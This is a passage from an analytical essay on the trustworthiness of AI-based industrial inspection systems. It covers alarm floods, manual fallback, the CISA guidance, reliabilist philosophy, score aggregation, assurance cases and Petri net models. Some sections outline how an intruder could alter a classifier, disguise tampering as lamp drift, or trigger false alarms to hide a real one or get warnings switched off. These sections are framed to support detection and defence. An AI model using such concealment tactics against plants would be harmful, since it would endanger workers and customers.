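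A careful intruder can also make an attack look like one of the other causes. If the intruder dims the lamp gradually over the network, the pictures and trays will match the pattern for drift, and the classifier's file will be intact. Only the record of changes to the lamp's setting would reveal the attack, so the factory should keep that record on a separate computer that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. Even experts with plenty of time can miss an attack, as the first investigation at the Saudi petrochemical plant showed.

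In all three cases, the operator first stops the belt, sets aside every part since the last successful test and calls for help. If the cell runs the tray test once per eight-hour shift, she may have to set aside 8,000 parts; with an hourly test, it would be at most 1,000. She can take these steps correctly if she knows that the inspection is unreliable, even if she doesn't know why. This counts against a strict reading of the claim that people act rightly only if they know the system's state.

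The next steps depend more on the cause. If a lamp is worn, a technician can replace it. After an attack, the staff should disconnect the cell, preserve its logs, restore the classifier from an offline copy and check the other cells. If the technician mistakes the attack for drift and logs in remotely to adjust the camera, the intruder may capture another password.

### Time pressure and alarm floods

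Operators who know the state of the system may still not have enough time to act on that knowledge. In Booz Allen's test, an AI model was active among the control systems about 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. An operator who spent ten of those minutes working out which of several alarms mattered would have only about six left to disconnect anything.

Process industries have long had guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, says an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, while more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. It says up to ten alarms should be manageable in the ten minutes after a major upset, but more than 100 is excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten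 minutes.

Alarm rates in real accidents have far exceeded these limits. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. A cyberattack could easily have the same effect. If an intruder disabled a network switch that served 20 cells, and each cell raised five alarms about lost connections, the operator would receive 100 alarms at once. An intruder might also deliberately cause a flood of alarms to hide the one that matters. Software can reduce the problem by grouping alarms with a common cause, for example into one message that the plant has lost contact with 20 cells.

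A plant can meet the guidance on alarm rates even when almost all of its alarms are false. If one operator supervised 300 inspection cells, each with the detector described above, she would receive about six false alarms an hour. This is just within the acceptable average, but only one alarm in 200 would be real. A plant should therefore measure the proportion of its alarms that are real as well as the total number.

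Simulators let researchers observe people under attack without danger. In 2020, Matthew Smith and colleagues asked 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator while attackers interfered with the collision avoidance, ground-proximity warning and instrument landing systems. The attacks caused unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, abandoned landings and diversions. They also increased the pilots' workload and their distrust of the affected system, and in 38% of cases the pilots switched that system off.

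Switching off a system that gives false warnings is reasonable, but it also removes protection against real dangers. An attacker can therefore lead pilots to disable the ground-proximity warning by triggering false alarms. An operator tired of false alarms could likewise switch off the inspection cell's detector. The result does not transfer directly to factories, because pilots regularly train for emergencies in simulators and most factory operators probably do not. Still, 93% of the pilots thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, and a factory could try something similar with a spare controller and a recorded attack.

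### Running a plant by hand

If operators no longer trust the automatic system, they may have to run the process without it, as the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro did in 2019. On 19 March, ransomware called LockerGoga encrypted files across the company, which had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro disconnected its plants from the network and refused to pay the ransom. Its smelters kept producing with more manual work. In the division that makes extruded aluminium profiles, staff worked from paper, and in some places retired employees came back to help because they remembered the older methods. A week after the attack, most of that division was running at 70% to 80% of normal output, but its building-systems unit was almost at a standstill.

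The Hydro case shows that manual fallback can work on a large scale, but it tested only part of the argument for intelligibility. The ransom demand made the attack obvious, so staff did not have to work out whether they were under attack, and the machines did not report false readings. While the attack was still hidden, people did no better than software. The intruders had entered about three months before the ransom demand, when an employee opened an email attachment.

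Few companies are confident that they could run their plants by hand for long, as Hydro did. Zorz reports that only 15% of respondents in the SANS survey thought their plants could lose central control and still run critical processes safely by hand for over 48 hours. Another 34% thought they could partly manage this, and 40% did not know. The 40% who did not know may be the more worrying result, because companies can test this.

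Forty-eight hours is also short compared with many ransomware outages. According to Hinton, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31% of ransomware incidents, and for one to three months in another 11%. In the previous year's survey, SANS Institute (2025) reported that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to remedy fully.

Security executives were much more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Of these, 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls and 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems. Only 14% reported routine technical testing, so they had little evidence for their confidence. The comparison is imperfect, since the two groups answered different questions and SANS does not state how many executives took part. Seven security vendors also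 sponsored the research.

The ability to operate manually probably varies widely between industries, since workers can open a valve by hand but can't weld car bodies as fast as a robot line. The SANS Institute found that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually.

The inspection cell falls in between. At the Siemens workers' pace of about five seconds per picture, one person could inspect roughly 720 parts an hour, so two could keep up with the belt. Keeping two people inspecting for 48 hours would take 12 eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks. If they caught 80% of the defects, two defective parts would pass every hour, which is ten times the classifier's normal rate but half the rate of the altered classifier that misses 40%. Inspecting by hand would therefore make sense only during the attack.

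Whether the inspectors could catch 80% depends on practice. Someone who has spent three years watching a screen may never have looked for a hairline crack in a real part, so she could understand that the classifier is compromised and still be unable to do its job. A short manual session each week would maintain the skill and let the factory measure how well its staff inspect without help.

### The guidance of December 2025

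In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its outputs, and to explore models that people can interpret. The guidance does not rely on such explanations, however. It notes that existing explanation tools are meant to help developers, and calls it "an open question" whether they would be adequate for operational technology. Results from Fung and colleagues and from Slack and colleagues support that caution.

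CISA wants staff trained to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. In the inspection cell, they would practise with the tray of known parts and the light meter. CISA adds that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training, which is critical in an emergency.

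The agencies also recommend that logs record an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If someone lowered the cell's lamp setting at 3 a.m., an investigator could then see whether the command came from a learned component, a technician's account or another device. The entry would not prove who was responsible, because an intruder may have stolen the account, but it would narrow the search.

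CISA recommends that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control as a fail-safe. It advises owners to set performance thresholds below which they switch away from an AI system, and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing it in their safety and incident-response procedures. It also suggests contracts that let the operator, not the vendor, decide when to disable AI features.

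A fail-safe for the inspection cell would have to protect both the operator and the customer, so it should stop the robot and either stop the belt or divert every part to a holding area. The tray test could trigger it automatically. The fail-safe would work even if the operator did not understand why the classifier had failed, but she would need to know how to start manual inspection. Engineers would need to find the cause before anyone switched the classifier back on.

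CISA's guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark for these measures. A company could write a manual procedure and never find out whether the night shift can carry it out. It could find out within a few hours by running an unannounced exercise on that shift, with the classifier switched off and known defects on the belt.

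## Whether intelligibility is part of trustworthiness or evidence of it

Rožanec and colleagues made people's understanding part of the definition of trustworthiness. Philosophers dispute whether it belongs there, mostly in discussions of scientific software and medical AI.

On the constituent view, intelligibility is part of trustworthiness, so a system that nobody can understand does not deserve trust, however well it runs. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (2023), for example, requires trustworthy AI to maintain suitable explanations of its whole supply chain, and treats transparency about high-stakes decisions as a fundamental right of the user. The argument is partly moral, since someone whose job application is rejected by software cannot learn the reason from the software's low error rate.

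On the evidence view, trustworthiness consists of reliability, availability, safety and integrity, and understanding a system helps people find out whether it has them. Someone with enough other evidence, such as a long record of correct service, would not need to understand the system.

On the means view, intelligibility matters only where it improves what people do. The heat maps at the Siemens factory were useful because workers missed fewer defects with them. A map that did not change the workers' decisions would have added nothing, even if it was perfectly faithful to the model.

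### The defence of opaque methods

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that she may lack access to the steps, or have access but be unable to check them. An engineer could print out every parameter of the inspection cell's classifier, but she would need years to check by hand the millions of calculations behind one classification.

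If justification required such a check, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of most computer simulations. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes another likely, even if the drinker does not know how the machine works.

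The standard form of the theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for thinking it is. They describe four sources of such reasons. The first is checking that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is comparing models built in different ways. One team did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. Infections peaked at nearly the same time in both, although 5% to 10% more of the population was infected in one. The third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

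So a record of success is only part of their case. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to give right results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up.

His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos, to separate convicted or wanted people from everyone else. It gave a random photo from the first group a higher score than one from the second about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because nothing in the network connects faces to what researchers know about crime. He adds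 that transparency would not help much, since showing which facial traits produced a score explains only the score. That seems too strong because, as he concedes in a footnote, an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant, which would be a good reason to reject it.

The inspection cell is an easier case for reliabilism than judging criminality from faces, because an inspector can cut a part open to see whether it is cracked, but no examination of a face can establish that its owner is a criminal.

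Others argue that requiring full understanding is too strict. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, notes that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by people, so demanding full transparency from AI may be unusually strict. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge, and finds that it can fail even when the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and has no reason to mislead. If that is right, treating intelligibility as part of trustworthiness would permanently rule out some systems, however much explanation methods improve.

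### An opaque machine with a perfect record

Suppose a supplier delivers the inspection cell's classifier in a sealed box and refuses to disclose how it works. Over 6,000 hours, the classifier catches all 60,000 defective parts that pass the camera. The original classifier would have missed about 1,200 of them.

If intelligibility is part of trustworthiness, the sealed classifier is not trustworthy. This is hard to accept when the classifier inspects brake parts, because drivers are safer with the sealed classifier than with one that engineers can study but that misses 2% of defects.

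On the evidence view, the record strongly supports a miss rate below one in 20,000, provided that the parts and conditions stay the same. That is a serious limit, as the first Ariane 5 launch showed in 1996. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system used software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the software tried to convert a value representing horizontal velocity to a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the value was too large.

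*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the accident in response to Humphreys's objection that one sufficiently grave error can undo a claim to reliability even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán replies that the cause of the error matters. If the error does not recur when engineers rerun the program under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and they can still consider the program reliable. If it does recur, the fault is systematic, and they need to find out which of their reasons for relying on the program was wrong, missing or unsuited to the new conditions.

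This advice is sensible for an investigation, but it helps little with a classifier whose parameters are fixed, because nearly all of its errors are systematic. It also comes too late to help anyone harmed by the first serious error.

The Ariane software was not opaque. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have detected the problem before launch. Understanding can provide evidence about conditions that have not yet occurred, which a record of past service cannot do. This fits the view that intelligibility is evidence of trustworthiness, but it counts against the claim that a long enough record could always replace understanding. It also shows that a readable program is safer only if someone reads it with the new conditions in mind.

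Engineers cannot read a learned classifier in this way, so they have to create the new conditions, for example by dimming the lamp or bringing in metal from another supplier. If the supplier of the sealed box allowed it, such tests would add more to the case for the classifier than another 6,000 hours of ordinary production.

### A machine that people understand but cannot rely on

Suppose the cell uses an old mechanical gauge instead of a classifier. Its arm is too short to reach the rims of wide parts, which make up 30% of production. It misses every defect in those parts and catches every defect in the rest. Any technician can explain each miss, but the gauge catches only 70% of defects.

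This gauge is not trustworthy on any of the three views, since even on the constituent view understanding is necessary but not sufficient. The technicians' understanding is still useful because it lets them send the 300 wide parts that arrive each hour to a person who catches 80% of defects, which raises the overall detection rate to 94%. If the gauge missed the same share of defects in no known pattern, checking 300 random parts an hour would raise the rate to only 77%.

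The means view explains this best. The gauge and the inspector together are more trustworthy because people know where to look, even though the gauge itself is no better than before.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make this wider system central to their criticism of Durán and Formanek. They object that a reliable computer does not guarantee reliable beliefs in the people who use it. If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may treat the label as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will probably be more cautious. Because the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another, Schmidt and Blatt want to assess reliability relative to the user.

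Their objection applies to the quality inspector, who reads the classifier's scores and decides what to do. It applies less to the robot that removes parts from the belt, because no one forms a belief before the robot moves. Schmidt and Blatt accept that assessing the machine alone may make sense when it is fully automated.

Users may need only a modest understanding. In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply to critics of their work on medical AI, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agree that doctors need not be programmers, but argue that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. The quality inspector would similarly need to recognise a bad picture and a doubtful verdict, without knowing how the network computes its score.

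### Two machines with the same record

Finally, suppose two inspection cells have inspected the same parts and given the same results for a year. Last month, an intruder replaced the classifier in one of them with a version that passes any cracked part that has a small mark on it. No marked part has arrived yet. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the altered cell has a dormant fault and still delivers correct service, although it has already lost its integrity.

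Anyone who judges by the service record alone has to trust both cells or neither. Durán's idea of reliability as a tendency gives a better answer, because the altered cell would fail on marked parts and is therefore already less reliable. But the owner cannot observe a tendency directly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a condition for knowledge called sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. A person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If the owner believes that a classifier is unaltered only because its record is good, she would still believe it after an alteration. By this standard she does not know that either classifier is intact, although she is right about one of them.

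Better explanations might not help her, because both classifiers are equally hard to understand and their heat maps for ordinary parts could look the same. But if she kept a hash of the classifier that engineers tested, she could check the installed files against it in seconds and detect the alteration without anyone understanding how either classifier recognises a crack.

This is a problem for the constituent view, because the check that separates the two cells does not depend on intelligibility. Durán and Formanek's list does not include a check for tampering either. Schmidt and Blatt note that the list's four sources are problematic when someone may attack the system, and that protection may require broader, ongoing tests. Comparing files would be a natural addition, and Durán and Jongsma say their version of the theory allows new indicators.

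### "Verifiable" and "justifiably"

According to a note in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), meeting expectations "in a verifiable way" includes demonstration by objective evidence. If the owner of the two cells never recorded a hash and has no other way to check, even the unaltered cell does not meet the definition, because nobody can demonstrate that its classifier is the one engineers tested. Recording the hash at the time of testing would provide that evidence without making the classifier easier to understand. The definition therefore makes evidence part of trustworthiness but does not specify what kind. According to another note, whether transparency or any other listed characteristic applies depends on the context, product and technology.

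The older definition of dependability, the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", is less clear. If justification depends on whether the process is reliable, as Goldman held, the owner is justified in trusting the intact cell but not the altered one. If it depends on the reasons she can give, she is equally justified in both cases, since her evidence is the same. Durán and Formanek require both a reliable process and reasons, which is the safer standard for a factory.

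Avižienis and colleagues also separate a system's ability to deliver correct service from confidence in that ability. Preventing and tolerating faults provides the ability, while removing faults and forecasting their effects helps justify the confidence. Understanding the system can help with all of this work, but their definition does not require it.

### Specifications and certificates

The choice between the views affects what a buyer writes into a specification and what a certifier asks to see.

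| View | Threshold for transparency | Certification on test records alone |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent | A separate minimum that good results elsewhere cannot replace | Never |
| Evidence | None, but a minimum strength of evidence for the other properties | Possible in principle, if the tests cover the conditions of use and rule out alteration |
| Means | A minimum for how well people perform with the system | Only if the tests include those people |

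Avižienis and colleagues allow a specification to omit attributes that a system does not need. A factory could therefore require explanations from software that rates its workers but set no separate threshold for explanations of rejected bottle caps. The view that intelligibility is part of trustworthiness is most convincing for the worker-rating software, because workers have a claim to reasons for their ratings. For the bottle-cap inspection cell, a threshold for people's performance would be more useful than one for transparency, because a supplier could meet a transparency threshold by adding a heat map that nobody uses.

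The evidence should also be stronger when mistakes would be more serious. Schmidt and Blatt illustrate this with a driver who passes a crowded bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. She can rely on her memory if a mistake would mean a small fine, but she should check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Brake parts likewise need a stronger test record than bottle caps.

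Test records are rarely enough for a certificate. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), developers of self-driving vehicles need to show that a component's required behaviour is defined and valid, that the component behaves as required when deployed, and that it will continue to do so. Test records mainly support the claim about behaviour in deployment. For the inspection cell, someone also has to judge whether the training pictures cover the right defects and what might change over the next few years.

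Schmidt and Blatt would therefore give certifiers a "construction model" of the system, which lists its main elements and how they interact, the crucial design choices, and the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This is far less than an explanation of every verdict, but it means that reliabilism still requires some transparency. Alvarado (2024) similarly argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability.

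On this account, the sealed classifier could not get a certificate despite its perfect record. The supplier could solve this by disclosing the design to the certifier in confidence. Most users would then rely on the certifier's judgment, as Schmidt and Blatt expect them to.

An assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence, could organize this information. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that manufacturers build such cases from those of their suppliers, matching each component's guarantees to the requirements of the others. The proposal concentrates on safety, but it would also suit inspection. The classifier's supplier might guarantee a 2% miss rate for a stated mix of defects if the pictures stay within a certain range of brightness, and the lamp's supplier might guarantee that brightness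 for 10,000 hours. A certifier could check that the lamp's guarantee meets the classifier's condition without understanding the classifier's parameters. Once the lamp had run for 10,000 hours, the factory would have to replace it or find new evidence, even if the cell's record was still good.

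## Combining the five properties, and where they conflict

A certifier with good evidence on each of the five properties must still judge the plant as a whole. Rožanec and colleagues call trustworthiness a composite but give no rule for combining its parts. The choice of rule can change which of two plants looks more trustworthy.

### Average, product and minimum

Suppose an auditor scores two plants from 0 to 1 on each property.

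| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reliability, availability, safety and integrity (each) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Product of the five scores | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The average puts Plant A first, while the product and the minimum put Plant B first.

Averaging the scores lets a gain in one property make up for an equal loss in another. Plant A scores 0.50 lower than Plant B on transparency but 0.19 higher on each of the other four properties, or 0.76 in total, and therefore has the higher average. This ranking also depends on the choice to weight the properties equally. If transparency counted for more than about 28% of the total instead of 20%, Plant B would come first.

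Averaging also gives a difference of 0.1 the same weight on every scale. An availability of 0.8 means nearly five hours of downtime a day, but a transparency score of 0.8 might only mean that the auditor ticked eight of ten boxes. If the auditor had scored transparency from 0 to 2 and the other scales stayed the same, Plant B would have the higher average. Multiplying the scores would still rank the plants as before, because the change would double both results.

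The product penalises a low score more heavily, and a zero on any property makes the whole result zero. It is easy to interpret when the scores are probabilities of independent events, such as completing a shift without a breakdown and completing it without an injury. A transparency score is not a probability, so the product of all five is hard to interpret. The ranking is also fragile here, because Plant A would overtake Plant B if it raised its transparency from 0.30 to 0.35.

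The minimum scores a plant by its lowest property. This suits cases where a high value in one property cannot make up for a low value in another, but changes in the other properties don't affect the score unless one of them becomes the lowest. For example, Plant A's availability could fall from 0.99 to 0.66 without changing its score.

The OECD publishes composite indexes and notes that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the numbers were calculated. A single trustworthiness score for a factory has the same problem. For a plant that makes brake parts, averaging is the worst of the three rules because a high transparency score could make up for a low safety score.

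### Counting the same fault twice

The five properties overlap, so one fault can lower several scores. Suppose a worn belt cuts the inspection cell's average running time between failures from 200 hours to 100. The cell's reliability over an eight-hour shift falls from 96.1% to 92.3%, and its availability falls from 98.0% to 96.2%. Averaging or multiplying the scores therefore counts the belt twice, while a confusing screen might count only once.

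Lists that include security can also count availability twice, because security already covers it. An auditor who scores both gives availability extra weight, perhaps without meaning to. Using the lowest score as the overall score avoids this, because counting a score twice does not change the minimum.

Narrower definitions would reduce the overlap. For example, the auditor could count only breakdowns under reliability and only deliberate changes under integrity. But some overlap would remain, because an intruder who stops the cell affects both its integrity and its availability.

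### A threshold for each property

Instead of combining the scores, a buyer can set a minimum for each. If the minimums are 0.95 for safety and 0.50 for transparency, Plant A fails on transparency and Plant B fails on safety. The buyer would reject both plants, a sensible outcome that a ranking cannot produce.

The Industrial Internet Consortium's *The Industrial Internet of Things* (2019) sets out a detailed version of this approach. Engineers define each property for each part of a plant, choose a way to measure it and set a target. One example is a Fujitsu system that shows managers what is happening on an assembly line for network equipment. For the assembly machines, the measure of reliability is the delay from unexpected downtime, with a target of less than 10% of operating time over a month. For the cloud storage, it is uptime, with a target of at least 99%.

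The Consortium also distinguishes between a minimum, which laws and regulations set and the company cannot negotiate, and a target, which reflects the company's own aims, budget and view of risk. A company can therefore accept less of one property to gain more of another, as long as none falls below its minimum.

Machines could apply thresholds too. *Assuring Trustworthiness in Dynamic Systems Using Digital Twins and Trust Vectors* (Budiardjo, Geater and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems exchange scores from 1 to 5 for security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience before they work together. A robot might require a 4 for safety and a 3 for reliability from a vehicle that brings it parts, and accept the vehicle only if it met every requirement. The scores could change during operation, so a vehicle with a damaged wheel might lose its approval.

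Budiardjo and colleagues liken the method to choosing a hotel by its star rating, which is quicker than comparing every feature. However, a single safety score doesn't show whether the danger comes from a sharp tool or a weak brake. They also acknowledge that resilience is harder to score than reliability.

Thresholds can be arbitrary near the boundary. A plant with a safety score of 0.951 would pass and one with 0.949 would fail, even if the auditor could not measure safety that precisely. Still, thresholds suit a definition with five different properties better than any of the three rules, because they require the buyer to state how much of each property is enough.

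### Assurance cases

Thresholds still depend on scores, and some evidence is hard to turn into a number. An assurance case can include test results, design documents and expert judgment. Its main claim for the inspection cell might be that the cell is fit to inspect brake parts at this factory for the next year. Several narrower claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
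|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses no more than 2% of defects | A test on parts that match current production | Metal from a new supplier |
| The installed classifier is the one that engineers tested | A comparison with an offline copy | An intruder with access to the copy |
| The robot stops when someone comes near | The safety controller's design and test records | A flaw shared by both of its channels |
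| Staff notice within a shift if the inspection fails | Unannounced exercises with known defects | Exercises held only on the day shift |

The engineers also have to explain why these claims are enough to support the main one. A reviewer might object that no claim covers what happens to parts already on the belt when the robot stops. The engineers would then have to add one, with evidence, whereas a high average score might have hidden the gap.

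An assurance case also handles overlap better. The claims about the miss rate and about what staff notice may both depend on the lamp's brightness. The engineers can record that brightness once as a shared assumption, so anyone who finds that the lamp has dimmed can see which claims to recheck.

Budiardjo and colleagues suggest justifying each score with an assurance case and checking the cases continuously instead of once a year. For example, if a machine approved for indoor use is moved outdoors, the old approval could stay in place for months until the next annual audit.

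However, a written argument can be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but it missed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A factory can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for reasons why the main claim is false.

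### Modelling a plant as a Petri net

Yu and colleagues take a more mathematical approach. They calculate a manufacturing system's reliability, availability and security from a model of its possible states. The model is a generalized stochastic Petri net, named after the computer scientist Carl Adam Petri. The method has four main steps:

1. Draw the plant's possible conditions and the events that change them.
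2. Give each event an average rate, such as one breakdown in 200 hours.
3. Calculate the probability of each state, and read the measures of trustworthiness from those probabilities.
4. Add a model of how malicious software spreads, and recalculate the measures as the infection grows or shrinks.

In a Petri net diagram, circles called places represent conditions such as "working" or "under repair". Tokens in the places show which conditions hold. A transition, drawn as a bar, represents an event. When it fires, it removes tokens from its input places and adds tokens to its output places. It can fire only if its input places contain enough tokens, so a repair cannot finish unless a machine is under repair.

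In a stochastic Petri net, each transition fires after a random delay. A generalized stochastic Petri net also includes transitions that fire immediately, such as an automatic switch to a spare controller. Each arrangement of tokens represents a state of the whole system. Engineers usually assume that the delays have constant rates, as in the simple reliability formula, which lets them calculate the probability of each state.

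In a small example, the inspection cell has one token, which is always in one of three places. We assume that an altered cell does not break down, which keeps the calculation short.

| State | What ends it | Average time until then | Share of time in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | A breakdown | 200 hours | 97.1% |
| | A successful attack | 5,000 hours | |
| Broken down | Repair | 4 hours | 1.9% |
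| Altered by an intruder | Detection and restoration | 50 hours | 1.0% |

Over a long period, the cell enters each state as often as it leaves it. If w, b and a are the shares of time that it is working, broken down and altered, then:

w/200 = b/4, w/5,000 = a/50 and w + b + a = 1

The first two equations give b = 0.02w and a = 0.01w, so w is 1/1.03, or 97.1%. This is the cell's availability if only correct service counts. An uptime counter that could not detect the alteration would show 98.1%, because the belt keeps moving while the classifier is altered.

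To find reliability, the engineer removes the transitions back to "working" and calculates the chance that the cell is still working correctly after a given time. For an eight-hour shift, this is:

R = e^(−8 × (1/200 + 1/5,000)) = 95.9%

The share of time without an alteration, 99.0%, is a simple measure of integrity. Transparency is not one of the states, and it can affect the result only by changing a rate. For example, if a better display helped staff detect and repair alterations in 10 hours instead of 50, the share of correct service would rise from 97.1% to 97.8%.

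Petri nets are most useful for larger systems. For 20 identical cells, listing each cell's state separately gives about 3.5 billion combinations. A net with 20 tokens in the same three places has only 231 states, because it counts the cells in each condition without recording which cell is which. This does not work if the cells differ, and a detailed model of a real plant can still become too large to solve exactly.

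### Attacks that spread

The three-state example treats attacks as isolated events. Malicious software can also spread from one machine to another, so the risk to a healthy machine rises with the number already infected. Yu and colleagues add a model of this spread to their Petri net.

Suppose a plant has several hundred connected cells. Early in an outbreak, each infected cell infects another every 25 hours on average, and staff take 50 hours to restore an infected cell. Each infected cell then infects about two others before staff restore it, so the outbreak grows. If restored cells can be reinfected, the outbreak levels off with about half of the cells infected. If staff restored cells in 20 hours, each would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out.

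*Modelling Availability Risks of IT Threats in Smart Factory Networks* (Berger, Bogenreuther and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes in its Petri net that staff close the security gap while they restore a component, so one attack can affect each component only once. This is reasonable if the repair includes a patch, but too optimistic if staff reload the same vulnerable software.

One study modelled a real factory that makes metal pallets for the car industry. Its information systems had three layers: a central server with the pallet designs, a transmission system, and the machines' controllers. Each component could be operational, failed after an error, failed after an attack, or waiting for information from the layer above. A simple machine could keep working while its controller waited, but a machine that made customised pallets had to stop because it needed the design for each one.

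The simulated attack hit the server two hours into a run of 25 hours. The team ran three versions of the factory 1,000 times each:

| Layout | Machine availability, compared with the existing factory | Pallets produced, compared with the existing factory |
|---|---|---|
| Customised pallets | 8% lower | 21% higher |
| Customised pallets and a backup server | 5% lower | 27% higher |

Output rose even though availability fell, because customised pallets need fewer holes and slots, so they take less time to make. A manager who looked only at availability would have rejected a change that increased production despite the attack.

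The backup server raised availability by only about 3%. Berger and colleagues explain that the attack spread quickly to the transmission system, which had no backup. The minimum rule describes this part of the factory well, because a second server helps little if its only route to the machines fails.

### What the models leave uncertain

The results of such models depend on rates that engineers may not know, especially the rate of successful attacks. If successful attacks happened once every 500 running hours instead of every 5,000, the cell's share of correct service would fall from 97.1% to 89.3%. An owner should calculate results for a range of attack rates and look for measures, such as faster restoration, that help across the whole range.

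Yu and colleagues used simulations to show that their method can produce consistent results. Comparing the results with the history of a real plant would better test whether they are right.

Researchers have since applied this kind of net to other systems, including command-and-control systems in *Trustworthiness analysis and evaluation for command and control cyber-physical systems* (2024). In *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Smart Grids Using GSPN*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021) calculate the reliability, availability and integrity of electricity grids, then combine them into a single value for trustworthiness. Combining them again raises the problem of which rule to use. In the three-state example, multiplying availability by integrity gives 96.1%, although the cell is both working and unaltered 97.1% of the time. The product is too low because it counts time in the altered state twice,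 once against availability and once against integrity.

Few studies evaluate the properties together. Zahid and colleagues searched for work that used models to evaluate the trustworthiness of production systems with AI, and selected 44 studies from 959 initial results. Safety made up 19% of the attributes these studies evaluated, security as a whole 18% and reliability about 10.5%. Confidentiality, integrity and availability together made up another 24%. Only about 8.5% of the work took a holistic view of trustworthiness. These figures are approximate because the paper sometimes describes them as shares of attributes and sometimes as shares of studies.

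Transparency is not among the 13 attributes in the mapping study. This may be partly because the search required one of the words trust, dependability, resilience, security or safety, and so would have missed studies of explanations that used none of them. The absence still matters for the five-part definition because it suggests that research on modelling failures and research on explaining AI have developed largely separately.

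Zahid and colleagues also found that most of the proposed methods evaluated one component or layer of a system and ignored risks elsewhere. Such evaluations could find the inspection cell's classifier and network each sound, but miss that a slow network can deliver the classifier's result after the part has passed the robot.

### Safety and availability

Improving all five properties at once would be hard even with a perfect rule for combining their scores. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of availability, which can conflict with safety and with confidentiality.

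Suppose the inspection cell's attack detector stops the line for an hour at each false alarm, so that staff can check that an intruder is not controlling the robot. It raises one false alarm every 50 running hours. In 200 running hours, the cell loses four hours to repairs and another four to false alarms:

A = 200 / (200 + 4 + 4) = 96.2%

These stops lower availability from 98.0% to about 96.1%, a loss of about 165 hours a year for a cell that runs day and night. If the owner requires at least 97%, the detector is unacceptable in this form. Shortening each check to half an hour would raise availability to 97.1% without making the detector less sensitive.

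Greater sensitivity can cause a lot of lost production time. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, but doubles the number of false alarms. If there is one attack every 10,000 hours, the stricter setting would catch one more attack every 1.1 million hours and add about 22,000 hours of stops over that time. The extra stops would not be worthwhile in a factory that makes bottle caps. Where an attack could kill someone, the owner would do better to add an independent safeguard than to accept so many stops.

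Mitchell and Chen (2013), in *Effect of Intrusion Detection and Response on Reliability of Cyber Physical Systems*, studied this choice with a stochastic Petri net model of 128 mobile devices that monitor their neighbours. Each device receives a score for how well it follows the rules, and the system treats it as compromised if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more compromised devices but also mistakenly flags more uncompromised ones. The system fails if at least a third of the devices are compromised, or if one attacks undetected for too long.

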